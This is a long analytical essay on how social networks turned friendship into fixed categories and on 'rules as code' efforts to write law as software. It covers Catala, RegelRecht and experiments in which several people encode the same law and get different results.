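MySpace went further with its Top 8, which displayed eight chosen friends in order on the user's profile. Anyone with nine close friends had to leave one out in public, and a person in third place could see who was second. A user in boyd's essay described removal from the Top 8 as a way of punishing someone without a word. The same user compared it to the birthday invitations that children hold over each other in the playground, and to a place on a friend's speed dial. Teenagers therefore ranked each other before MySpace, but a birthday party was brief and few people ever saw another person's speed dial, while the Top 8 was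 always on display. MySpace later let people display more than eight friends, but the list still had a cut-off.

According to notes on a December 2006 talk, Joho the Blog's *[leweb] danah boyd* (2006), boyd said that public lists and comments changed what it meant to be a friend, because users were "writing their entire community into being". The notes also describe people adapting the software to their own purposes. Friendster's users invented fake profiles, which the company tried to remove. MySpace let users put web code into the boxes on their profiles, and teenagers used it to redesign their pages until the pages felt like their own.

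Ethnography is a good way to discover duties and slights that no survey designer would have thought to ask about, but it can't show how common they were. Because boyd also had no record of how the same people had treated their friends before they joined, the essay is better evidence that the sites gave people new problems than that the sites changed what they wanted from friendship.

The humorist Scott Brown noticed a different problem, that Facebook friendships never lapsed on their own. Friends from elementary school, friends from old jobs and the friends of ex-girlfriends all stayed on Brown's list, and Brown complained of having lost "the right to lose touch". Ending one of these friendships took a deliberate act, which the other person might discover. This resembles Lanier's worry about teenagers who can't start again somewhere else, though for most adults it was presumably no worse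 than a nuisance.

### Attempts to put the gradations back

The companies noticed that a single category was too crude. In 2007 Facebook began letting users sort their friends into lists and share a post with only one of them. The lists were private, which avoided the insult of the Top 8. But users had to make them by hand, and in 2010 Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said nobody wanted to make lists and that only about 5% of users had done so. The following year Facebook started filling in some lists automatically and provided ready-made ones for close friends and acquaintances.

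Google built Google+, which opened in 2011, around the idea. Users were asked to put each contact into one or more "circles", such as family or coworkers. Contacts didn't have to accept a request, and Google told them that someone had added them, but not to which circle. *Talking in Circles* (2012), by Kairam, Brzozowski and colleagues, used the site's logs, surveys and interviews to study how people used circles. Active users often shared posts with selected circles, which they had organized around parts of their lives, shared interests and how close they were to people.

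These results conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different users and different services. The Google+ study covered active users of a service that made sorting part of adding a contact, while Zuckerberg was describing everyone on a service where sorting was optional and tedious. Google closed the consumer version of Google+ in 2019, but that is weak evidence about circles because Google+ was competing with a network that people's friends already used.

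The low use of Facebook's lists could mean that people were content with one big category, or that they disliked recording their feelings about each other, even privately. People grade their friendships all the time in deciding whom to call and whom to invite, but they seldom have to go through everyone they know. Lists restore these gradations but require the user to state them, so in Agre's terms they are still a grammar, though a more detailed one.

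Some later features require less disclosure and agreement. Facebook lets a user "unfollow" a friend, which hides that person's posts without breaking the link or notifying them. This is close to how people drift apart offline. Instagram's "close friends" list, introduced in 2018, is private and needs nobody's agreement. People on the list can tell they are on it because posts shared with the list carry a green mark, but they can't see who else is. Someone who hears about a post she didn't receive may still work out that she isn't on the list.

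Lanier's lock-in theory predicts that the friend link would be nearly impossible to remove, and the evidence is mixed. Ellison and boyd describe what looks like lock-in: photo, gaming and location services copied the practice of listing contacts and "Friends", and other companies built their own products on the links in popular social networks. But they also observe that streams of posts, such as Facebook's News Feed, had become a more prominent part of what people did on these sites, so the friend link survived but mattered less.

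### The gender field

Facebook users pushed back against the site's gender field. For its first ten years the site offered only male and female. In 2008 it began pressing people who had left the field blank to fill it in, partly because its software was producing sentences in which a user had tagged "themself" in a photo. Many users objected to the two options. In February 2014 Facebook gave its American users more than fifty terms and a separate choice of pronoun, and a year later it added a box where they could type their own term.

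In this case the people whom the categories didn't fit got the company to change the categories. But in *The Gender Binary Will Not Be Deprogrammed* (2017), the media scholar Rena Bivens examined how Facebook had handled gender over those ten years and found that the underlying system had changed less. The sign-up page still required new users to pick male or female. If they later chose one of the new terms, the system sorted them again by their pronoun, and advertisers could still target only men or women.

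Users could therefore describe themselves as they liked while the company kept using the old categories at Agre's final stage, elaboration. Bivens studied the software, not its users, so her work cannot show whether ten years of choosing between two boxes affected how anyone thought about their gender. It does show that critics and defenders of a redesigned form need to look beyond the form itself.

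### A changed word or a changed practice

Many users would find the worry about friendship overblown. In *You Are Not a Gadget*, a response to Lanier's book, the blogger Steve Grossi says that no one thinks Facebook friends are actual friends. People started saying "Facebook friend" when they meant the weaker kind, much as they had long said "pen friend". Researchers drew a similar distinction, with boyd capitalizing "Friends" when she meant the ones on a site. The Society Pages describes how the American comedian Jimmy Kimmel promoted a National UnFriend Day for people to clean out their lists, a joke that depended on the audience knowing the difference. In a reply to Smith, RFE/RL adds that people can be just as falsely friendly at a cocktail party.

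The meaning of "friend" was never very stable. Bakardjieva, a communication scholar, retells a story from the writer Eva Hoffman, whose Polish-Jewish parents emigrated to Canada. They refused to call acquaintances "friends", as people there did, and kept the word for their closest and most tested relationships. Bakardjieva says she has felt a similar resistance when reading studies of friendship on the internet. If two people use the word so differently, their answers to a survey asking how many friends they have will partly reflect what each means by it.

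Researchers would do better to ask what people do. If only the word "friend" has changed, someone may call more people friends, but the same sort of people as before will help her move house, hear about her divorce and visit her in the hospital. If the practice of friendship has changed, her conduct should change too. She might confide in different people, keep up with old classmates she would once have forgotten, or take offense that someone isn't linked to her online when nothing else has gone wrong between them. To test for Nguyen's application capture, a researcher would have to find out whether she consults the list when deciding whom to invite or judging whether she is lonely.

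The survey evidence mostly concerns close friendship, and it favors the view that only the word "friend" changed. Will Reader of Sheffield Hallam University found that people had around five close friends whether or not they used social networking sites, according to Plus' *will you be my friend*. The psychologist Robin Dunbar reported similar results in a 2016 paper based on two surveys of British adults. Respondents averaged more than 150 Facebook friends but considered only about 28% of them genuine friends, and they would turn to about four people in a crisis.

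These numbers rule out the crudest version of the worry, that users mistake everyone on the list for an intimate friend. They are weaker evidence about subtler changes to friendship. Reader compared users with non-users, who may have been different to begin with. Dunbar believes that limited time and attention fix how many close friends a person can have. If he is right, the number would have stayed at about four however much Facebook had damaged friendship. The count also doesn't distinguish four friends who meet every week from four who mostly press "like".

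In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. These users spent more time with friends and family than users who kept their accounts, and also more time watching television alone, and they reported slightly higher well-being. Facebook therefore took some time away from friendship in person. But the experiment removed the entire service, including the feed, the groups and the advertisements, so it can't show how much of the effect, if any, came from the way Facebook defines a friend.

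Comparisons over longer periods have a different problem, because friendship was already changing. In *Faux Friendship*, an essay in Utne Reader, the American critic William Deresiewicz writes that industrialization took people away from their extended families and packed them into cities, where friends had to fill the gap. The classical ideal of one rare and devoted friend gave way to a circle of better and lesser friends long before people had online profiles. Deresiewicz doesn't defend Facebook, but he thinks it sped this process up without starting it. The friend button therefore can't account for the whole difference between friendships in 1985 and in 2015.

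The clearest changes were among acquaintances, whom surveys of close friends leave out. People now had to answer unwanted friend requests and decide whether to remove people they would once have forgotten. This changed what people did, even if they never confused a Facebook friend with a real one. It is harder to tell whether the changes went deeper for teenagers, as Lanier feared. A 40-year-old in 2010 had learned what a friend was long before social networking sites existed and could treat their use of the word as a second meaning, while a 13-year-old was learning both meanings at once. To test the fear, researchers would have needed to follow similar teenagers with and without accounts over several years, but as the sites spread, those without accounts became fewer and less typical.

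## The case for executable rules: public, equal and checkable

Defenders of executable rules start with newcomers, who benefit less from human judgment than regulars do. In a library, for example, the regulars already know how loud is too loud and that the librarian minds less after five, while a newcomer learns the limit when the librarian walks over to her table. Critics worry about what people lose when software replaces the librarian's judgment, but the newcomer has less of it to lose.

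### Learning the law by breaking it

Jeremy Bentham, who coined the word "codification", thought all of English law put most people in the newcomer's position. In 1792 a judge, Sir William Ashhurst, praised that law to a grand jury, and Bentham wrote a point-by-point reply, *Truth versus Ashhurst*. Much of English law was common law, which judges build up by deciding cases. Bentham compared this to training a dog. The owner explains nothing, waits for the dog to misbehave and then beats it, and "this is the way the judges make law for you and me". When a court stretches an old offense to cover something new, the first defendant is punished under a rule he could not have read beforehand.

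Bentham wanted a complete written code that gave reasons for its provisions, so that people could understand them and object to them. He proposed that people draw up contracts on paper with the relevant law printed in the margin. A judge who found a gap in the code would refer it to the legislature rather than fill it. Savigny thought no code could be complete, and Hart's warning about settling questions in the dark applies to Bentham's legislature too. But the complaint about the dog doesn't depend on completeness, because if a code covered nine cases in ten, the people in those cases could still know how the law applied to them.

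This is an argument for publishing rules, and rules written in software can be kept secret. A woman who finds out what a social network's filter forbids only when it removes her post learns the rule as the dog does, by being punished, and without the reasons an English judge would have given in open court.

### Rules that only insiders know

Unwritten rules also affect who holds power in a group. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, which began as a talk in 1970, the American feminist Jo Freeman described women's liberation groups that had rejected leaders and formal rules because they considered them oppressive. Freeman argued that these groups had rules anyway. Members who were friends outside the meetings talked things over beforehand, listened to each other more attentively and repeated each other's points. These friends made most of the decisions, and the group couldn't take away their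 authority because it had never granted it. The other women could tell that something was going on but didn't know how to become part of it.

Freeman wanted the rules for making decisions to be open to everyone, which she thought "can happen only if they are formalized". She didn't expect formal rules to end the friendships or the influence that came with them, but the other members would have rules they could hold the friends to.

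The essay draws on Freeman's experience in the movement and doesn't compare groups with and without written rules. It also concerns rules applied by people, so it supports formalizing norms more than encoding them. Still, it qualifies Oakeshott's and Scott's admiring view of practical knowledge, because the people who have that knowledge don't share it with everybody. For example, a claimant whose cousin works at the benefits office will hear which documents the staff really want to see, while a recent immigrant has to rely on the leaflet.

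### The same file, different answers

Even insiders can't always predict a decision, because it may depend on who makes it. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. They asked underwriters at an insurance company to set premiums for identical files. The company's executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. It was 43% among the staff who valued claims.

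Courts show large gaps too. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) reports that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 88%. The insurance study is better evidence because the underwriters all read the same files, whereas the judges heard different people. But differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

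A program gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts. Kahneman and his co-authors weigh this advantage with an equation from statistics, in which the average squared error equals the square of the bias (the average error) plus the square of the noise (the standard deviation of the errors). If a family is entitled to €100, and different officers' calculations average €100 with a standard deviation of €20, the officers' average squared error is 0² + 20² = 400. A program that always pays €110 is never right, but its average squared error is 10² + 0² = 100, a quarter of the officers'.

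The program's mistake is also easier to fix, because a programmer who finds it can correct it for every family at once, though it affects all of them until then. Some of the noise may only have moved from the calculation to the facts that clerks enter. If two clerks disagree about whether a grandmother who stays four nights a week lives in the household, they will enter different facts and the program will return different amounts.

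### The reading that nobody publishes

Governments have calculated taxes and many benefits by computer for decades, so at some point a programmer read the statute, or somebody's summary of it, and decided what it meant. The critics mostly compare a program with a person who reads the law and applies it, which is no longer how these taxes and benefits are calculated. Hildebrandt fears that programmers will fix the meaning of a rule in advance for every future case. The defenders' central reply is that programmers did this long ago, and that hardly anyone outside the agency has seen the result.

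In France, for example, a system designed in 1990 processed all income tax returns, as Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) report in *Catala*. It consisted of 80,000 lines in a language that only the tax office used and 6,000 lines of hand-written C, a general-purpose programming language. Researchers had to reverse-engineer it to find out how it computed the tax. Only the handful of experts who maintained it could check whether it followed the law.

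Agencies also translate the same law separately. A group of Austrian members of parliament complains that public authorities, provinces and private providers implement the same rule differently, according to News.at's *Law as Code* (2026). Matthias Schmid of Germany's digital ministry calls the loss between text and software the "translation gap". His slides, also titled *Law as Code*, argue that legal provisions are basically algorithms, which programmers now have to reconstruct from prose. That is too sweeping, since nobody could run the German civil code's requirement of good faith as an algorithm. Merigoux and colleagues more carefully claim that this is true of some law, such as taxes, pensions and family benefits, where the categories are well defined and nobody expects much judgment.

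Translating rules into code can go wrong even without a hard legal question. French military pay included 174 different bonuses and supplements. Contractors with no real connection to the people who knew the military statutes tried three times to modernize the pay software, and the state then had to scrap it. Some military spouses received paychecks of three cents, and others learned years later that they owed the state enormous sums.

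If an encoded reading of the law already exists, publishing it gives people something to contest. A claimant's adviser could point to the line that counts a student grant as income and argue that it misreads the statute. This is the defenders' best argument, because they can accept nearly everything Hildebrandt says about interpretation and use it as a reason to publish the code. But the argument applies only to decisions that software already makes, and gives an agency no reason to automate those that officials still make by judgment, such as whether to excuse a late claim.

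### Writing the text and the code together

*Cracking the Code* (2020), an OECD paper by James Mohun and Alex Roberts, makes the case for rules as code, in which the government itself would issue an official version of its rules in code. A PDF of a statute does not count, because a computer can display it but can't calculate anyone's entitlement from it. Agencies, companies and charities could all build on the official version instead of each paying to translate the rules into code.

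In the OECD report, Mohun and Roberts also propose that policy officials, drafters and programmers work together from the beginning. Usually, officials settle a policy, drafters turn it into a bill, and programmers see the text only after the legislature has passed it, when it is too late to fix an ambiguity.

New Zealand's Better Rules project tried this in early 2018. Policy officials, legislative drafters, service designers and programmers spent three weeks together on existing laws, including one that gives people on low incomes a rebate on their local property taxes. They first agreed on the concepts, such as who counts as a ratepayer, then mapped the decisions and used the same model to write both text and code. If a programmer in such a team can't tell whether a lodger's rent counts as income, the drafter is there to change the sentence. This was an easy test, though, because the team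 was willing and wasn't trying to get contested legislation through parliament on a tight deadline. News.at reports that New Zealand now uses the approach for SmartStart, a website where parents arrange family benefits.

OpenFisca, open-source software from France, represents existing tax and benefit law as formulas. It stores the amounts used in the formulas separately, each with the date it took effect, so it can calculate what a family should have received three years ago. The same formulas can run on one household, to tell a family what it can claim, or on a representative sample of the population, to estimate what a reform would cost. An opposition politician can change a rate and see which households would lose money before anyone votes on it. Bentham wanted citizens to be able to criticize the law as well as obey it, and software like this presumably helps them do so.

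### One benefit in Catala

Statutes are awkward to program because they state the general case first and the exceptions later, sometimes much later. Merigoux and colleagues give the example of an American tax rule for people who sell their homes. The rule first exempts the profit from tax if the sellers owned and lived in the home for at least two of the previous five years. A later paragraph caps this exemption at $250,000, and another raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples. A single seller with a profit of $400,000 therefore owes tax on $150,000, while a qualifying couple owes none.

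Programmers often have to list the special cases first and the general case last, so their code follows a different order from the statute and is hard for a lawyer to compare with it. Catala avoids this by keeping the statute's order.

A made-up child benefit shows how it does so. The law has three sentences:

1. A household receives €100 a month for each child.
2. If the household earns more than €4,000 a month, it receives €50 for each child.
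3. For a child with a disability, the household receives €150.

The first sentence is a default. Catala builds on default logic, where such a rule has the form *a : b / c*. If *a* is true and *b* is consistent with everything known about the case, then *c* follows. Here *a* means that the household has a child, *b* that no exception applies, and *c* that the household gets €100. A household with one child and an income of €3,000 gets €100. If its income rises to €4,200, the second sentence overrides the default and the household gets €50. A new fact has canceled an earlier conclusion, which can't happen in ordinary deductive logic.

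Now suppose the child in the household earning €4,200 has a disability. Both exceptions apply, and the law doesn't specify which takes precedence. In an ordinary program, the family might get €50 or €150 depending on which test the programmer wrote first, and any mistake could go unnoticed for years. Catala lets the drafters rank the exceptions. If they haven't, the program reports a conflict and returns neither amount, so someone has to ask what the legislature meant.

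The drafters still have to make a choice that the text left open, as Hildebrandt said they would. But they know they are making it, and they may be able to make it before any family has claimed. That depends on somebody thinking to test the program on a household that triggers the conflict, because it doesn't appear otherwise.

Smaller choices are easier to miss. Catala measures durations in days, so whoever encodes the American tax rule has to decide how many days make two years. If they choose 731 because one of the years was a leap year, a seller who lived in the house for 730 days could owe tax on the entire profit.

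Merigoux and colleagues also used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the core steps in translating Catala into a simpler programming language are correct. The proof takes the Catala code as given, so lawyers still have to check that the code matches the law by reading each provision beside its translation. While encoding the law on French family benefits, the team found a bug in the official software that applies it.

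### Laws that suit encoding

Supporters don't think all law should be made executable. The American law professor Harry Surden offers a way to choose in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* (2011). Legal theorists have long argued about whether the law determines the answers to cases or leaves judges free to pick them. Surden thinks that question is too general to help anyone building software, because determinacy varies from one part of the law to another. A government should instead ask of each provision how far the usual legal materials lead competent lawyers to the same answer. A minimum voting age would do very well on this test, while a rule that a judge must act in a child's best interests would do badly.

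A single provision can also be easy to apply in most cases and hard in a few. The made-up child benefit is easy to apply until a couple separates and their daughter spends alternate weeks with each parent. It is then unclear whose household she belongs to. Surden's test therefore needs a threshold. If lawyers would agree on 99% of a million claims, they would disagree on 10,000, and the agency needs some way to recognize those claims as they come in.

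Matthew Waddington, who drafts legislation in Jersey, is more cautious about what the code should do. Waddington wants drafters to mark up the logic of a law, such as which conditions are alternatives and which exceptions override which rules, and to leave the meaning of its words to readers. Suppose a law bars vehicles from a park, except for ambulances on call and vehicles with a permit. Few people would dispute its structure. A reader could use software to check each condition in turn: whether she has a vehicle, whether it is an ambulance on call and whether it has a permit. If she is on roller skates, she has to decide for herself whether they count as a vehicle, and a court may disagree with her.

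This version belongs near the mild end of Diver's spectrum and avoids most of the critics' objections. It also gives up most of the savings, because software that leaves the reader to interpret the hard words can't pay or refuse a benefit on its own. Schmid lists staff shortages among the reasons Germany should take up the idea now. A ministry that can't fill its vacancies will be under pressure to let the reading aid decide cases.

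### The projects in late 2026

The Dutch government is publicly developing a system called RegelRecht. Its engine takes a law and a set of facts and returns a result with a full record of the steps that led to it, according to the project's description on code.overheid.nl. The developers test the encoded laws on example cases, many of which come from the explanatory memoranda that accompany Dutch bills. These memoranda are a sensible source because they show what the drafters expected the law to do.

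On 3 December 2026 the developers changed the engine so that an override takes effect only if it is in the version of the law in force on the relevant date. An amendment from this year therefore can't affect a claim from last year. This deals with part of Diver's complaint that code falls behind the law, though somebody still has to encode each amendment.

RegelRecht has collected about 22,000 files of Dutch legislation, but its working test set covers only a couple of dozen laws. The project keeps the results of automated "enrichment" in separate branches, one of which is named after Anthropic's model Claude. This suggests that language models now do some of the encoding.

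Other European governments are at an earlier stage. A multi-year European action plan was launched in March 2026 at a congress of 250 policymakers, lawyers and technical experts. It calls for shared standards and joint experiments, according to Digital Government's *Presentation of Rules as Code action plan* (2026). In September, an Austrian parliamentary committee backed a resolution asking the government for a report on the subject. News.at reports that the legal text would remain binding and that people would still make the decisions that involve discretion. The committee voted down the Greens' request for more, including a budget, a timetable and statutory protection against automated decisions. The resolution sets no deadline, and the OECD lists an earlier Austrian pilot as inactive.

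Germany's federal, state and local governments plan to start a three-year trial called "Law as Code" in early 2027. Hesse (2026), in *Gesetze als Programmcode*, describes one candidate method, Rulemapping, which turns a provision into a visual decision tree. Software could then decide the cases that the rules clearly settle, and officials would decide those that call for discretion. In a tender notice, *Rahmenvereinbarung über die Bereitstellung einer Software sowie begleitender Unterstützungsleistungen* (2026), the digital ministry (BMDS) also sought up to three suppliers of lawmaking software, for as much as €4 million over four years. The contract may include "legal engineering", so private companies could help encode the law.

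Leaving discretionary cases to people is hard because someone or something must first identify them. An application for an unusual but safe house may fit every field on the form. The software would then treat it as routine, and the official who could make an exception would never see it.

The most ambitious German argument comes from *Law as Code*, a paper by SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation. It starts from the claim that AI can already run the state, or soon will be able to. The paper argues that if the government provides no authoritative version of the law's logic, AI systems will work out their own. Twenty years ago the unpublished reading came from a contractor's programmer, and now a language model may supply a new one for each case.

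SPRIND also presents Law as Code as a modern statute book that would neither change the law nor decide individual cases. Yet it wants the state to determine "with binding effect how our law is to be understood and applied digitally". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a statute book leaves courts and citizens to interpret its words. If every office's software has to follow the state's interpretation, a claimant will face that interpretation first, and she will need time and probably a lawyer to get a different one from a court.

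Abu Dhabi already has a system in use. On 2 November 2026 its government signed an agreement with OpenAI on what it calls the Machine-Readable Government initiative, which converts policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the government's account, in which OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates, beginning with a pilot on food imports. The government also says that officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it and that they make the final decision. Both safeguards are useful, but an assessment can be traced to the right rule and still rest on a misreading of it, and an official with 200 applications waiting may not look closely enough to notice.

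### Promises and measurements

Supporters promise faster decisions, fewer errors, consistent treatment and law that people can inspect. Speed gets the most attention. The headline of Essaid (2026), *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, gives a target rather than a result, a fall "from days to minutes".

Since October 2025, a project in the German state of Thuringia has been testing whether coded rules and AI can speed up building permits. Hesse reports that, according to the ministry, the project has successfully checked several dozen applications. That shows the software can process real applications in two rural districts. Showing that it does the job better than experienced officials would require giving both the same applications, then comparing their answers and the time they took. The Austrian resolution at least asks the government to estimate how pilot projects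 would affect the length of procedures and the quality of the law.

Consistency is the easiest promise to keep, since a program like RegelRecht is consistent by design. It is much less certain that publishing the program helps people. Bentham wanted a legal code that ordinary people could learn, but few claimants will ever read Catala. Advisers, journalists and opposition politicians may read it for them, as the researchers who found the French bug did. A government could test whether publication helps by counting how many people open the explanation of their decision, how many of them object, and how many of those objections succeed.

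## Does the code say what the norm says? Experiments in encoding law

Publishing an encoded rule is most useful when the code is a fair reading of the law, or when somebody can tell that it isn't. Researchers have tested how well people encode law by giving several people the same legal text and comparing their programs. The experiments are small, but they show where the programs go wrong and who ends up deciding what the text left open.

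### One speed limit, 52 programs

A speed limit ought to be easy to encode, because the program only has to compare two numbers. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues presented an experiment that tested this. They gave 52 programmers the speed records of a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute and a realistic set of speed limits for the route. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Each had two weeks to independently write a program that would find the violations and issue mock tickets.

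*Strict-ish liability?*, published in Practical Ethics, reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. All the students had the same speeds and limits, so the difference came from how they used them.

A made-up drive shows how this can happen. A car travels at 54 mph in a 50 mph zone for two minutes, slows to 49 behind a truck for a few seconds, then returns to 54 for another minute. A sensor records its speed once a second. A program will issue 180 tickets if it treats every reading above 50 as an offense, two if it groups consecutive readings, one if it allows a single ticket per trip, and none if it ignores the first 5 mph over the limit. A police officer doesn't have to choose between these methods, because she pulls the driver over, which ends the speeding, and writes one ticket.

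The researchers varied the instructions, telling one group of students to implement "the letter of the law". Some of those students found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would, since most officers overlook the first 5 or 10 mph over the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes the alternative as coding the law's intent, which means tolerating minor infractions. The researchers also prepared a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer checked. The researchers concluded that programs for the same law could vary widely unless a legislature or police force took precautions such as writing a specification and testing the software rigorously.

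On hills, the car exceeded the speed limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it, so a program with no tolerance would have fined a driver who was doing her best to comply. Encoding the letter of the law is therefore not a neutral choice. The researchers later asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub reports that all of them said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

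The programs may have disagreed less than the range of results suggests. The range depends only on the two most extreme programs, so a couple of eccentric students could have produced it while everyone else roughly agreed. The experiment also compared the programs with each other, not with the tickets real officers would have written for the same drive. It therefore shows that encoders can disagree about a simple law, but not which of them came closest to the norm.

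### Fifteen tools for one bankruptcy provision

*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) set a task in which some answers were plainly wrong. An American bankruptcy court can release people from many of their debts, but the law lists exceptions. The task covered three: debts from fraud and similar wrongdoing, family support such as child support, and certain educational debts. A debtor must still repay these educational debts unless doing so would impose an "undue hardship" on her and her dependents. Fifteen teams had up to five hours to build a web page that asked a debtor questions and told her how the exceptions applied.

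Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, who were advanced students or recent graduates. The other six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student.

Courts apply the three exceptions to each debt separately, so a woman who owes both child support and student loans must pay the child support but may still get relief from the loans. This part of the law would pass Surden's test because lawyers agree on the answer. Yet only two of the 15 tools gave correct and complete advice about all three kinds of debt. One came from the nine teams without a law student, and the other from the six that had one.

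The computer scientists tended to think that the statute's words were enough. They spent a median of seven minutes researching the law online, while the law students spent 31. Several teams decided that people could escape their fraud debts by taking out a student loan. One programmer said this "doesn't seem right", but thought it was what the text meant. Other tools stopped asking questions as soon as a user said she owed child support, so she would never learn that she might get relief from her student loans.

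The law students said nothing wrong when they discussed the law directly, but the programs often didn't reflect what they understood. Most mixed teams worked from an outline or flowchart drawn up by the law student. Some of these outlines and flowcharts didn't specify what should happen after a user answered "yes", or how to handle someone with several debts, so the programmer had to guess. In one team, the law student noticed that the tool skipped a question. The programmer replied that any problem must be in the outline, and they left the tool as it was.

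A few tests would have caught these errors. A debtor can have only eight combinations of the three debts, or twelve counting whether repaying the educational debt would be a hardship. A law student could have written down the right answer for each combination before the programmer started. The researchers found the mistakes in a similar way, by running each tool on hypothetical debtors with several debts. But the teams left most of the testing to the programmers, and in half of the mixed teams the law student did none.

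Both successful teams had talked about the law at greater length. In the pair of computer scientists, one thought the exceptions depended on each other until their partner looked up the statute and persuaded them otherwise. In the mixed team, the law student read court rulings aloud, asked his partner how the code worked, and ended up writing his instructions in a form close to code. New Zealand's Better Rules project tried to arrange similar exchanges by putting drafters and programmers in the same room, but two teams are too few to show that the talking led to their success.

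They are also too few to show that law students don't help. One success in six is hardly different from one in nine, and one more correct tool would have doubled the mixed teams' success rate.

The computer scientists' confidence is more worrying. Escher and colleagues asked the participants whether overworked courts could let clerks without legal training record the tool's answer as the official outcome of a case. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists said yes, and none of the six law students did. Two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners also said no, including the one on the successful mixed team.

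The participants were students working for a few hours, much as volunteers build tools at a weekend hackathon or a small charity. Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to companies that have refined their software over many years. The experiment also compared the tools with the law, not with what a debtor would otherwise rely on. If she can't afford a lawyer, she may rely on her own reading of the statute, and she could easily make the same mistakes as the computer scientists. The tool might still do more harm, because it would repeat the same mistake for every user and she might trust it more than her own reading.

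### How "undue hardship" became a poverty line

None of the nine computer science teams recognized that "undue hardship" was legally ambiguous. Six repeated the phrase and left the user to decide whether it applied to her. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, where the phrase concerns the burden on employers. One left the phrase out, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to discharge.

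All six mixed teams saw the problem. One law student refused to encode the phrase, and his team's tool sent people with student loans to a lawyer. The other five teams made the test stricter than the one judges apply.

Most American courts use a three-part test called Brunner, after the case it comes from. The debtor must prove that she couldn't maintain a "minimal" standard of living if she had to repay, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that she has made a good-faith effort to repay. Courts in the First and Eighth Circuits, two of the federal appeal regions, use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances. Half of the mixed teams included only Brunner, which would mislead a debtor in Boston, which is in the First Circuit. Asking where the debtor lives would easily fix this mistake.

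A "minimal" standard of living is harder to encode. Many of the law students replaced it with the federal poverty line, which Escher and colleagues put at $30,000 a year for a household of four.

Suppose a mother of three earns $36,000 a year. Rent, food, childcare and medicine cost her $35,000, and her student loan payments would add $4,800. If she pays them, she will have $31,200 left to cover $35,000 of expenses. A judge could well decide that she can't maintain a minimal standard of living and move on to the other two parts of the test. A tool that compares her income with the poverty line will classify her as ineligible. Subtracting the loan payments first would make no difference, because $31,200 is also above the line.

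Debtors like her sometimes win. Escher and colleagues point out that many courts have discharged the loans of people who weren't living in poverty. Another team asked users of its tool whether they would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities", although judges have said a debtor may keep some small comforts, such as a television or a pet.

The poverty line can also be too generous, because income alone is a poor measure of hardship. A family of four that earns $29,000 and lives rent-free in an inherited house would fall below the line, but a judge who looked at the family's expenses might conclude that it could afford to repay.

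The law students chose strict wording because they thought computers needed sharp categories. One complained about a vague phrase, saying "we won't be able to code it". But sharp categories don't have to be harsh. Although the students picked a low number, a program can compare a debtor's income with twice the poverty line, or $60,000, as easily as with the line itself.

Escher and colleagues want other researchers to investigate whether encoding vague law generally makes it harsher. Five teams working on one provision can't settle that, especially as Brunner was already the stricter of the two tests and one law student believed courts had become very strict in applying it.

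The six teams that repeated the phrase came close, by accident, to Waddington's proposal that code should handle the logic of a law and leave the reader to interpret its words. Their tools didn't make the law harsher, but they gave the debtor little help. Few explained the phrase, and those that did mostly linked to long articles or large databases. The debtor might well assume that hardship means destitution and give up.

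### Different code, same law

In late 2020 Australian researchers asked three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of the country's Copyright Act. In the first week they worked separately on exceptions that let people use copyrighted work for purposes such as study, parody and news reporting. In the second week they spent two hours agreeing on key terms, then encoded sections on what copyright covers and what infringes it.

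Their programming language, Turnip, requires coders to define basic terms, called atoms, before writing any rules. An atom is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the work is a computer program". The researchers measured how similar two coders' work was by dividing the number of atoms the coders shared by the average number they had defined. If one coder defined 40 atoms and another 60, and 20 were the same, the similarity would be 20/50, or 40%.

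The average similarity was 4.27% in the first week and 57.64% in the second. The first figure overstates how much the coders disagreed, because it came from comparing the text of their atoms, so two names for the same thing counted as different. The researchers then cleaned up the files by standardizing capital letters and verb tenses, removing words such as "the", and repairing rules that wouldn't run.

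| Average similarity | Week 1, before cleaning | Week 1, after cleaning | Week 2, before cleaning | Week 2, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 4.27% | 39.62% | 57.64% | 84.86% |
| Rules | 0% | 16.85% | 1.01% | 38.72% |

Much of the disagreement in the first week was therefore about naming and formatting. In the second week, most of the rules still differed after cleaning, but different rules can have the same effect. For example, a coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or split it into "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", with the same result in every case.

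The coders did something similar with a right to rent out certain works "other than a computer program". One wrote a single rule that applies only if the work is not a computer program. Another wrote a general rule, an exception for computer programs, and a third line stating that the exception overrides the rule. The first version is simpler, but the researchers considered both technically sound.

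Coders also differ in how finely they divide the text. One of the Australians treated "research or study" as a single atom, while another separated the two. The researchers preferred the finer division, partly because an Australian court had considered research and study separately. By contrast, in *Explainability by design*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) told their coders to keep an adjective with its noun, so that "divorced spouse" becomes one term. Either convention can work, but a team that mixes them will have trouble combining its files. If one file contains "divorced spouse" and another contains "divorced" and "spouse" as separate terms, the computer will treat them as unrelated unless somebody adds a rule to connect them.

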